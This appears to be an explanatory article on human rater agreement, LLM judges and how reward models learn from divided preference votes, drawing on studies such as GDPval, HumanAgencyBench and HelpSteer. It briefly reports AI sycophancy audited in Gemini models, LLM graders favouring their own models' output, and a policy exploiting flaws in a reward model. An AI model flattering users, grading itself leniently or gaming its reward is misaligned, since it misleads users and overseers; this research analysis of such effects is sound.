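Suppose the workers label each reply "harmful" or "not harmful", and each worker has a 79% chance of giving the answer most people would give. Two workers agree if both give the majority answer or both give the other one, which happens 0.79² + 0.21² = 67% of the time. A system that always gives the majority answer agrees with a single worker 79% of the time.

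The system therefore agrees with people 12 percentage points more often than they agree with each other. It predicts the majority answer better than any one worker does, but that doesn't prove its judgement is better. On replies that most people get wrong, like the one about honey, it would be wrong every time and still score just as high.

The 79% figure also assumes that all the replies are equally divisive. Suppose instead that workers always agree on a third of the replies and split evenly on the rest. Two workers still agree 67% of the time, but now no system can do better than 67% against a single worker, because nothing can predict a coin flip. In general, if two raters agree on a fraction $A$ of the items, the best possible agreement with one rater lies between $A$ and

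$$0.5 + \sqrt{\frac{A - 0.5}{2}}$$

In HealthBench, where physicians split on 22.5% of cases, the ceiling on a grader's agreement with individual physicians is somewhere between 77.5% and 87%. A grader that agreed with them 78% of the time could be close to that ceiling or well below it. To find out which, a developer needs several labels per item to distinguish divisive items from clear ones.

### Comparing two systems

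Suppose most people would prefer the company's new chatbot's reply to the old one's on 60% of prompts. For each prompt, the company shows both replies to one worker, who again has a 79% chance of making the majority choice. The new chatbot wins when most people would prefer its reply and the worker agrees with them, or when most people would prefer the old reply and the worker disagrees. Its measured win rate is 0.60 × 0.79 + 0.40 × 0.21 ≈ 56%.

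The system's lead over 50% has shrunk from 10 points to 5.8. The number of prompts needed to detect a lead is roughly proportional to one over the square of that lead, so the company needs about three times as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, it would need 194 prompts with perfect labels and 581 with these workers. The multiplier is one divided by the workers' PABAK of 0.34.

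This kind of noise pulls the win rate towards 50% but doesn't reverse the order of the two chatbots, so a large enough test will find the right winner. A bias that workers share can reverse the order if it favours the worse chatbot. Suppose the old chatbot writes longer replies, and workers choose the longer reply on 30% of prompts regardless of quality. Even if they judge the other 70% perfectly, the new chatbot wins only 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the time and looks worse. Adding prompts, or more workers with the same bias, makes the company more confident in the wrong answer.

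Shared errors can also push a score above the ceiling. If the company trains its harm predictor on labels from the same five workers who label the test set, the predictor can learn their quirks as well as the true scores. Its correlation with those workers' labels can then exceed $\sqrt{r}$, but its correlation with labels from five new workers would be lower.

### Do automated graders beat physicians?

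Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. They usually justify this by comparing how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. The result depends on whether they hold the judge and the people to the same standard.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 health consultations from HealthBench for use in Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether AI replies met particular criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements (kappa 0.51, F1 0.756). A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements to produce the final labels. All nine automated graders tested matched the final labels better than the two physicians had matched each other. The best, a version of the open model Qwen, had an F1 score of 0.851 and a kappa of 0.70.

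Hisada and colleagues point out that the final labels had resolved differences between individual physicians, which could account for the graders' entire lead. Whenever the two physicians disagreed on a yes-or-no judgement, one of them must have matched the final label. If the group kept the labels on which the two physicians agreed, the average physician matched the final labels on 75.6% of judgements plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or 87.8%. Judging from the kappa, the two labels were about equally common, so this figure is roughly comparable with the F1 scores. No grader reached it. This comparison favours the physicians because their own labels went into the final set, so it would be fairer to compare the graders with a third physician.

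The same issue arises when the new rater is a person. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a TikTok hate-speech dataset and agreed with the crowd workers more than the workers agreed with each other. The paper cites this to justify using majority labels. But an extra crowd worker would also agree with a majority more than with a single colleague. If each worker has a 79% chance of giving the majority answer, a sixth worker will match the vote of five others 75% of the time and a single colleague 67% of the time. An expert's agreement with a majority is informative only if it is clearly higher than an extra worker's would be.

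### GDPval

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI models on realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the researchers also built an automated grader based on GPT-5.

Each verdict was scored 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts was one minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a win counted as half an agreement. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the grader and an expert.

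Both figures measure agreement with a single expert, so they can be compared directly. The grader agreed with an expert about five percentage points less often than another expert did. It could be much further below a perfect grader, because the formula above puts the ceiling between 70.8% and about 82% if we ignore ties.

Raw agreement makes both the experts and the grader look better than they were, because the experts usually preferred the professional's work. The published win rates for GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 range from 12.5% to 47.6% and average about 33% (the Claude figure includes ties). A grader that always chose the professional's work would therefore agree with the experts roughly two thirds of the time, about as often as the GPT-5 grader did. The GPT-5 grader may still be useful, since it can pick out cases where the model did better, but its agreement rate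 isn't good evidence that it does.

After a rough correction for chance, the experts' agreement with each other is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues say they didn't use kappa or alpha because their scores are ordered, but Krippendorff's alpha has versions for ranks and numbers, so they could have reported it.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues think is because those models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Raw agreement would rise anyway when one side wins most of the comparisons. More worryingly, the grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which the researchers link to evidence that language models favour their own output. Such a bias would shift a model's score in one direction, and adding tasks wouldn't remove it. Patwardhan and colleagues still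 recommend expert comparisons as the main method.

Even experts disagree about whose work is better. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings.

### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 scored each reply, starting at ten points and deducting points for faults on a list. As a check, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 replies, about five workers per reply.

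Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the mean human score, and 0.320 between each worker and the mean of the other workers. This is a fairer comparison than the Japanese one because o3 and the individual workers were both compared with a panel's average. The panel for o3 had one more worker, but that makes little difference.

If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation here, 0.320 implies that one worker's reliability was about 0.20. An extra worker would score about 0.34 against the full panel, and a perfect predictor of the crowd's average view would score about 0.75. By this estimate, o3 predicted the crowd's view much better than a typical worker did, but fell well short of perfect.

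Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowd workers aren't a source of ground truth on these behaviours. When o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3. But they had designed the scoring rules that o3 was applying, so their judgement isn't independent evidence that the workers were wrong.

When o3 and three other language models acted as judges, alphas between the models ranged from 0.718 to 0.797, higher than o3's alpha with the human average. The models may have applied the rules more carefully than the workers did, or they may have made the same mistakes as one another.

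*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a similar pattern when two human raters and five language models labelled 90 items with categories such as "answered" and "not addressed". Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with a human. The kappa between the two humans was only 0.17, but one of them was a non-expert who agreed little with any other rater. Beating that figure would therefore be weak evidence that a judge is reliable, and the paper doesn't treat any model's agreement with a human as sufficient evidence either.

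Choosing a different judge barely changed the ranking of chatbots in *HumanAgencyBench*. For each behaviour, the other judges' rankings of 20 chatbots had a correlation of at least 0.914 with o3's. Each chatbot's score was an average over 500 tests, which cancels most of the errors that vary from test to test. However, if all the judges shared a mistake, the ranking could be wrong even though it barely changed between judges.

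### A kappa of 0.71 that fell to 0.21

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited 8,830 replies from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honesty. A Gemini model served as the judge and scored the severity of sycophancy from 1 to 5. A separate yes-or-no score recorded whether the tested model had refused or complied. Five people rated 73 of the replies to check the judge.

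The first version of the paper reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 among three main raters. Keough withdrew the figure after failing to reproduce it from the data. It seems to have come from an early draft that used three raters' labels for 18 replies and left out a fourth rater, who agreed with no one.

The recalculated mean kappa between pairs of raters was 0.21 for severity. Comparing this with the earlier 0.71 overstates the correction, because the recalculated figure for the yes-or-no verdict was 0.58. (It was 0.52 with a pair that Keough had excluded because one rater gave every shared reply the same label.) Agreement is harder to reach on a five-point scale, and ordinary kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement. But the paper's main findings concern severity, so 0.21 is the more relevant figure. The raters weren't independent, since Keough was one of them and three others were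 family members, so the paper presents their ratings as a consistency check and not as ground truth.

The judge's verdicts agreed well with the panel's, with a kappa of 0.78 (confidence interval 0.42 to 1.00) and an accuracy of 95.9%. However, the panel flagged only nine replies, and the judge missed three of them. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 88% accurate.

The judge's severity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the panel's averages. Noisy human ratings probably explain only part of this. If one rater's reliability was about 0.21, the average of about three raters would have a reliability of about 0.46, and a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at about 0.68. The choice of replies probably also lowered the correlation, because Keough gave priority to those on which the judge's repeated votes had differed most.

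Keough combined three votes from the same model on each reply to make the judge more reliable. In a later test, four judges each voted three times on each of 1,200 replies. Differences between replies accounted for 67.2% of the variance in the votes. Of the rest, slightly more than half came from differences between judges and 46% from the same judge changing its score between votes. If we count both as error, these figures imply that averaging three votes from one judge would raise reliability from 0.67 to 0.75, while averaging one vote from each of three judges would raise it to 0.86.

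### More items or more raters?

Suppose the company can afford 1,000 ratings and wants to know its chatbot's average harm score. It could have one worker rate each of 1,000 replies, or ten workers rate each of 100. If different workers rate each reply, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_W^2/K}{N} = \frac{K\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_W^2}{NK}$$

$N$ is the number of replies and $K$ is the number of workers per reply. For a fixed total of $NK$ ratings, a larger $K$ always makes the average less precise. With the company's earlier variances of 0.30 between items ($\sigma_I^2$) and 0.70 within items ($\sigma_W^2$), the standard error is 0.03 points with one worker per reply and 0.06 with ten.

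Real evaluations can follow the same pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared ways of distributing a fixed number of ratings across documents to rank systems. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

Using several raters per item makes more sense when new items take a lot of work to prepare. If preparing an item takes as much work as $c$ ratings, the best number of raters is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_W^2/\sigma_I^2}$. In GDPval's public set, a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, while an expert needed 109 minutes to grade a model's attempt. A new task therefore took at least 3.7 times as long as a grading. With the company's invented variances, the best number would be about three raters, which happens to be the number Patwardhan and colleagues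 used.

Extra raters are also useful when the company wants a system to reflect the range of opinion. Suppose 60% of people would call the fasting reply harmful. One system answers "harmful" 60% of the time, and another always does. On average, the first matches a single worker's label 52% of the time and the second 60%, so the test gives a higher score to the system that doesn't reflect the disagreement. With twenty workers, the company could see the split and compare each system's answers with it. If the systems give probabilities instead of answers, one label per item can be enough, because the better forecast has the lower squared error on average (0.24 for a prediction of 60%, compared with 0.40 for a prediction of 100%).

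### Google's simulations

Dataset builders often collect three to five labels per item. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology trace this habit to a 2008 study about labels for training models, not testing them. They used simulations to find out how many labels a test needs.

Pandita and colleagues first fitted a statistical model to real datasets, including DICES, D3 and a collection of 107,620 social media comments labelled for toxicity. For each simulated item, they drew the probability that people would choose each label. They then drew $K$ human labels and $K$ responses from each of two AI models. Model A used the same probabilities as the people, while between 10% and 40% of model B's probabilities came from random noise. Model A was therefore always better, and they measured how often a test would detect this.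 They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 human labels, with 1 to 500 per item.

In every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to separate the models on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. A companion study of seven datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could work better than fewer. Based on the simulations, Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that developers who score a system against the majority vote should generally add items, while those who want to capture the full range of opinion should add raters.

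These results seem to conflict with the formula for the company's average, but the simulations are unusual in that both AI models also give $K$ responses per item. Raising $K$ therefore makes the estimates for the models more stable, as well as those for the people. A developer whose system gives one fixed answer to each item won't get that extra benefit. The finding that 1,000 labels are enough also applies to the most favourable measure for each dataset, and to models that differ by the amount of noise the researchers chose.

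The simulations also treated every label as coming from a new person, but in practice a strict worker affects every item they rate. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the exercise by resampling real labels while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same raters had labelled each batch of 20 comments, while in DICES every rater had labelled all 350 conversations. The table gives the smallest number of labels that separated the two models when 30% of model B's responses were noise, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

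| Data and measure | Ignoring who gave each label | Tracking raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, match with majority vote | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, match with spread of labels | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| DICES, match with majority vote | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES, match with spread of labels | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |

For the toxicity majority vote, the number of labels needed rose fivefold, though the true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold because Pandita and colleagues tested only nine totals. The DICES totals didn't change, but the evidence for a difference in majority-vote accuracy weakened, with the p-value rising from 0.019 to 0.045. When only 20% of model B's responses were noise, 25,000 labels were enough for majority-vote accuracy if the analysis ignored who gave them, but even 50,000 were not enough if it tracked raters.

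The company's harm scores show why tracking raters matters. If the same five workers score every reply, differences in their severity add 0.20 / 5 = 0.04 to the variance of the chatbot's average score. The standard error therefore can't fall below 0.2 points, however many replies they score. Hiring more workers would lower that minimum. If the company only wants to compare two chatbots, it can avoid the problem by having the same workers score both.

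The best numbers of raters in these simulations are less certain than they look. Pandita and colleagues report both accuracy and a weighted form of recall that equals accuracy by definition. Yet for D3, the best design was 10,000 labels with 100 raters per item for accuracy, and 5,000 labels with one rater per item for recall. The advice to add items when scoring against a majority vote also doesn't hold in DICES with forty raters per item. The simulations don't support any particular number of raters as well as they support the finding that repeated raters make a test less precise.

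### When majority votes can't be reproduced

In 2022, *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* reported an attempt to replicate the labels of nine highly cited test datasets. For three of them, the majority votes had zero reliability because the raters agreed no more than chance would produce. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging labels from any number of such raters would still give zero reliability. Even a perfect system would have an expected correlation of zero with these labels, so the labels couldn't be used to tell which of two systems was better.

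The study also included a smaller pilot with highly qualified raters, whose labels were consistently and significantly more reliable. The items alone therefore don't explain the zeros, and for those datasets, choosing better raters improved reliability more than taking a vote among poor ones.

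## What does a model learn from labels on which people disagree?

A model can learn from split votes what share of raters chose each reply, but not whether everyone had a slight preference or two camps had strong and opposite ones. Later training can then make the model favour the majority's choice almost every time, even if the majority was modest. Some methods keep more of the disagreement, but they need information that many preference datasets lack, such as how strongly each rater felt or which rater cast which vote.

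### From votes to behaviour

Training on human preferences usually follows the steps OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example replies, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

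The most common way to fit a reward model is still the Bradley–Terry formula, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If replies A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The model's predicted probability $P$ that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards, A's minus B's. If a share $p$ of raters choose A, the average training loss is $-p\ln P - (1-p)\ln(1-P)$. This loss is lowest when $P$ equals $p$, which makes the gap $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

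Suppose a user asks the company's chatbot for a week-long fasting plan. Reply A gives the plan, and reply B declines and suggests seeing a doctor. If 70% of raters choose A, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every rater slightly prefers A and picks it 70% of the time, or 70% of raters strongly want the plan and 30% strongly object to it. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases.

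Pooling the votes can also hide a good compromise. In the table, the two camps score each reply out of 10. Reply C gives the plan with a medical warning.

| | A: plan | B: declines | C: plan with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of raters | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 30% of raters | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 |

C has the highest average and nobody dislikes it, but 70% of raters would choose A over C, so A gets the highest reward.

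Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the majority's lead. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has weight $\beta$, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the original odds of A over B by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If those odds were even, the policy produces A 70% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, matching the raters, but the odds rise to about 4,800 to 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this amplification of majority views "preference collapse" in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

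### How often do raters prefer the same reply?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had been trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of other contractors with 69.6%, so most of what the models learned was common to this pool of contractors. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported only about 63% agreement between its researchers and crowd workers. Anthropic also asked the workers how strongly they preferred a reply, but dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

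More recent figures vary with the stage at which researchers measured agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people had scored each comparison from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers then kept only the three scores closest to one another, and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart.

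This filter guarantees a high kappa. If three scores lie within two points of each other, the average squared difference between pairs of them is at most 8/3. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.95, so the squared difference between two scores from different comparisons would average at least about 7.6. Kappa therefore couldn't have been much below 1 − 2.67/7.6 = 0.65, however much the original raters disagreed. Similar filtering raised kappa in an earlier dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after the same two steps, and removing comparisons that averaged out to a tie raised it to 0.878.

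Discussion also raises agreement. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked AI-written research reports. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed their differences, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters could accept any number of replies, and they chose exactly the same set for 62% of situations.

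Raters also change their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one reply much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is small, but it suggests that individual raters' inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement between raters.

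Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, attribute most disagreement to taste instead. Raters preferred opposite replies on 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. Among the disagreements the researchers read, length was a factor in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while errors in the replies were a factor in only 14% and 24%. But they inferred these causes by reading the replies, and no rater judged the same pair twice. Some disagreements they attributed to length may have come from hasty judgments on pairs where length was just the most visible difference.

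### Which errors average out?

Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. If 70% of raters prefer A but everyone clicks the wrong reply 10% of the time, A gets 66% of the votes, and the log-odds in its favor fall from 0.85 to 0.66. More votes make the estimate more precise.

Errors that raters share don't average out. Anthropic told its crowd workers to reward honesty but didn't expect much fact-checking, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the workers often preferred replies with dead links. Suppose 60% of raters choose a reply with a dead link over an equally good one without it. The fitted reward for including the link is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, though the correct reward is zero or less. Collecting more votes reduces the margin of error from about 0.4 with 100 votes to about 0.04 with 10,000, but it doesn't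 move the estimate toward the correct value.

A developer can sometimes turn a shared bias into random error. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured the second reply in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or that people may favour what they read last. Randomising the order would make a preference for the last reply help good and bad replies equally often, but it would not remove a preference for convincing links.

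Collecting more labels from the same pool of raters also doesn't remove preferences specific to one group. If 90% of raters belong to a group that chooses A 80% of the time, and the other 10% to a group that chooses it 20% of the time, A gets 74% of the votes. If the company's users are split evenly between the two groups, only half of them prefer A.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd judgments in MultiPref, where two screened experts and two crowd workers judged each pair of replies. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

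Chance could produce such reversals even if the groups did not differ. If all four people had a 70% chance of choosing A, then in cases where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups would pick opposite winners 26% of the time. The win rates of the six language models compared are better evidence. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' changed these rates by 1.9 percentage points (the standard deviation across models), while Jha's figures imply that chance alone would change them by about 1.0. The groups therefore seem to differ, but less than the reversals suggest.

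### Majority votes, soft labels and variance

Developers can handle a split vote in several ways, and each extracts something different from it.

| Method | What it learns if 70% choose A |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins, as if everyone had chosen it |
| Soft labels | A leads by a reward gap of 0.85 |
| Mean and variance | How good each reply is on average, and how much opinions of it vary |
| Several reward models | Seven models in ten prefer A |
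| A model for each rater | Which raters prefer A |
| Group-aware objective | How well each reply serves each group |

With a majority-vote label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so nothing in that pair limits how confident the reward model becomes. With soft labels, which record the share of votes, the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.85. Training on every vote separately gives the same result, because the losses on the individual votes average to the soft-label loss.

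Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared reward models trained on majority votes and on soft labels, using a small Llama model. After training on MultiPref, majority votes did better on the RewardBench benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%), and soft labels did better on the PPE-P benchmark (59.3% against 57.1%). After training on HelpSteer3, soft labels did slightly better on both. Soft labels had a clearer advantage in giving realistic probabilities on PPE-P. When Fang and colleagues used the rewards for reinforcement learning, the system trained with the majority-vote reward model soon deteriorated because it exploited flaws in that model. They don't report the same quick decline for soft labels, although another reward model, not a person, judged the results.

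Soft labels don't make a reward model good at recognising divisive replies. Zhang and colleagues found that training on all votes lowered the model's average confidence from 79% to 67% even on pairs where MultiPref's raters agreed. The gap between the model's scores for two replies was smaller for a divisive pair than for an agreed one only 44% of the time, so using a small gap as a sign of disagreement was slightly worse than guessing. The model would learn the 0.85 in the example for a pair that many people had judged, but for a new pair it has to predict from the text alone whether people would split.

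Another approach is to predict both the average opinion of a reply, $\mu$, and its standard deviation, $s$. With normally distributed opinions, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70% share fits a difference of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1, but it fits a difference of 5.2 with a combined standard deviation of 10 equally well. Fang and colleagues prove that votes alone can't fix this scale.

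Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by using how strongly raters preferred a reply. They treated a difference of under 0.5 between two replies' scores as a tie, one up to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one, which gives the scale fixed points. On MultiPref, their model chose the preferred reply as accurately as Bradley–Terry did (66%). It ranked divisive pairs above agreed ones 62% of the time, which is an improvement but still far from dependable.

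Fang and colleagues instead added two labels to each reply, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. With labels from one AI judge, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to 80.4%, but on PPE-P it was 58.2%, slightly lower than with plain soft labels. The judge's labels may have given the model extra information about which replies are good, so the rise on RewardBench isn't clear evidence that modelling the variance helped.

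### Modelling groups and individual raters

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models so that the share of them preferring a reply matches the share of raters who do. On four datasets, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always picks a winner could. For a 70–30 split, a model that always picks a winner has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09. That is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley–Terry model that predicts 70% has no error. With several models, however, a developer can train a separate chatbot on each one and offer users consistent alternatives.

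These models needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is everyone's second choice. If half rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, every pair again splits 50–50, but now C is everyone's second choice. A developer who sees only anonymous votes on pairs can't tell which reply is the compromise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that researchers need rankings of three or more replies to identify hidden types of rater. OpenAI's contractors gave such rankings in 2022, but OpenAI split them into pairs for the Bradley–Terry loss.

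If the developer knows the groups, it can train a reward model for each and optimise for the worst-off group. This is the idea behind MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method. In the fasting example, it selects C, whose lowest score is 6, over A, whose lowest score is 1. But the choice would be the same if the objectors were 3% of raters instead of 30%, so the result depends heavily on who counts as a group.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, modelled individuals instead, using the labels and explanations that four people had given in VariErr. A classifier given a single label and explanation identified who had written them 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When it was given the average of 50 by the same person, with much of the items' own content removed, it was right 96.4% of the time. The differences between the four people were therefore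 stable, though some were writing habits, such as giving longer explanations or using more words like "might".

Chen and colleagues then trained a separate version of a language model, Qwen3, for each person. These versions predicted their person's labels with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for the best method that instead put 50 of the person's past answers in the prompt. A further step, called CAPO, trained each version to prefer its own rater's explanation to another rater's explanation for the same label. Accuracy fell to 62.7%, but an AI judge matched the output to the right person 32.8% of the time, up from 30.0%.

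Some of the improvement over prompting probably came from learning the task rather than the person. Comparing the separate versions with one model trained on everybody's labels would show how much. The method also needs hundreds of labels from each rater and has no good way to start with a new rater.

### When several answers are acceptable

Asking raters to choose one reply can hide that they would accept both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Either year can be a sensible answer, but a system that rewards a single winner learns only one.

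Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge replies to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three people separately marked each reply as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority of their raters. Chua and colleagues argue that feedback pipelines that keep only the top reply discard this agreement that more than one reply is acceptable.

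The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted a given reply 72% of the time, and at least two of the three replies on 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore shows that people accepted many replies, but not that they agreed about which ones. The written reasons are better evidence. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, two of three people accepted a reply that balanced principle against career, although all three had accepted a more pragmatic one.

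Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt made the replies labelled A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36 and C's 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and breaking ties alphabetically would produce much the same pattern.

Bradley–Terry training gives two good replies the same reward if raters split evenly between them. Uneven splits are a problem because a 70–30 vote between two good replies produces the same reward gap as a 70–30 vote between a good reply and one that 30% of raters mistakenly prefer. Asking raters whether each reply is acceptable, as well as which is better, would separate these cases. Fang and colleagues' low and high bars provide the same kind of information.

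### The case for pooling

A chatbot that doesn't know whether a user wants the fasting plan must either give it or decline. If it always gives the plan, it does what 70% of users want. If it copies the split by giving the plan at random 70% of the time, it matches the user's wish only 58% of the time. Varied responses are useful for stories or images, but they are a weakness with dangerous requests because a user can ask again. If a chatbot refuses such a request 70% of the time, a user who tries five times has an 83% chance of it complying at least once.

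Training a separate model for each rater also takes more data than most projects have. HelpSteer3's comparisons came from more than 6,400 people, who gave roughly 20 to 30 labels each on average. With 20 labels, an estimate of how often a particular rater prefers the longer of two replies has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If raters' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, using the average for all raters would be slightly more accurate. Weighting the two estimates by their precision would reduce the typical error to about 7.5 points, so pooling data across raters helps even when the aim is to model individuals.

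Another reason to limit the number of models, according to Halpern and colleagues, is that extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. A developer can accept these arguments for deploying one model and still keep every rater's votes. The developer could then use the votes to find a compromise like reply C, or to change whose preferences count most if someone with the authority to decide asks for that.

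## When can human judgements serve as ground truth?

Human judgements can serve as ground truth when the label has a definite meaning and there is good evidence that the raters apply it correctly. Agreement between raters is part of that evidence for some labels but nearly irrelevant for others. The word "harmful" can refer to a medical fact, public opinion, a company's rule or a decision about what a chatbot ought to do, so raters who disagree about whether something is harmful may be answering different questions.

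### One correct answer, observed with error

The traditional position is that every item has a correct label, which raters sometimes miss. Kucharski describes a livestock competition where people guessed the weight of an ox in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, and people guessed both above and below it.

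In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to apply this idea to categories. Their method starts with provisional labels, such as majority votes, and uses them to estimate how often each rater gives each label when a given answer is true. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. If $\pi_t$ is the prevalence of answer $t$ and $x_j$ is rater $j$'s label, then

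$$P(t \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto \pi_t \prod_j P(x_j \mid t)$$

Suppose the company's chatbot recommends a dose of a painkiller, and three workers judge whether the dose is dangerous. Worker A catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Workers B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 20%. A labels the reply "harmful", and B and C label it "not harmful". If half of the replies in the batch are harmful, the two products are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 for "harmful" and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.016 for "not harmful". The probability that the reply is harmful is therefore 0.072 / 0.088, or 82%, even though most of the workers labelled it "not harmful". If only 5% of the replies were harmful, the probability would be 19%.

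This makes sense for a question about a dose, since people who misjudge it are wrong however many they are. But the basic method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, as with the honey reply. It also produces a "true" label for any question, even one with no single answer. Kucharski asks whether someone who labels a statement "gratitude" is wrong because two others chose "approval". Munir and colleagues use the term "noisy sensor" fallacy for treating such people as faulty instruments.

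### Disagreement as information

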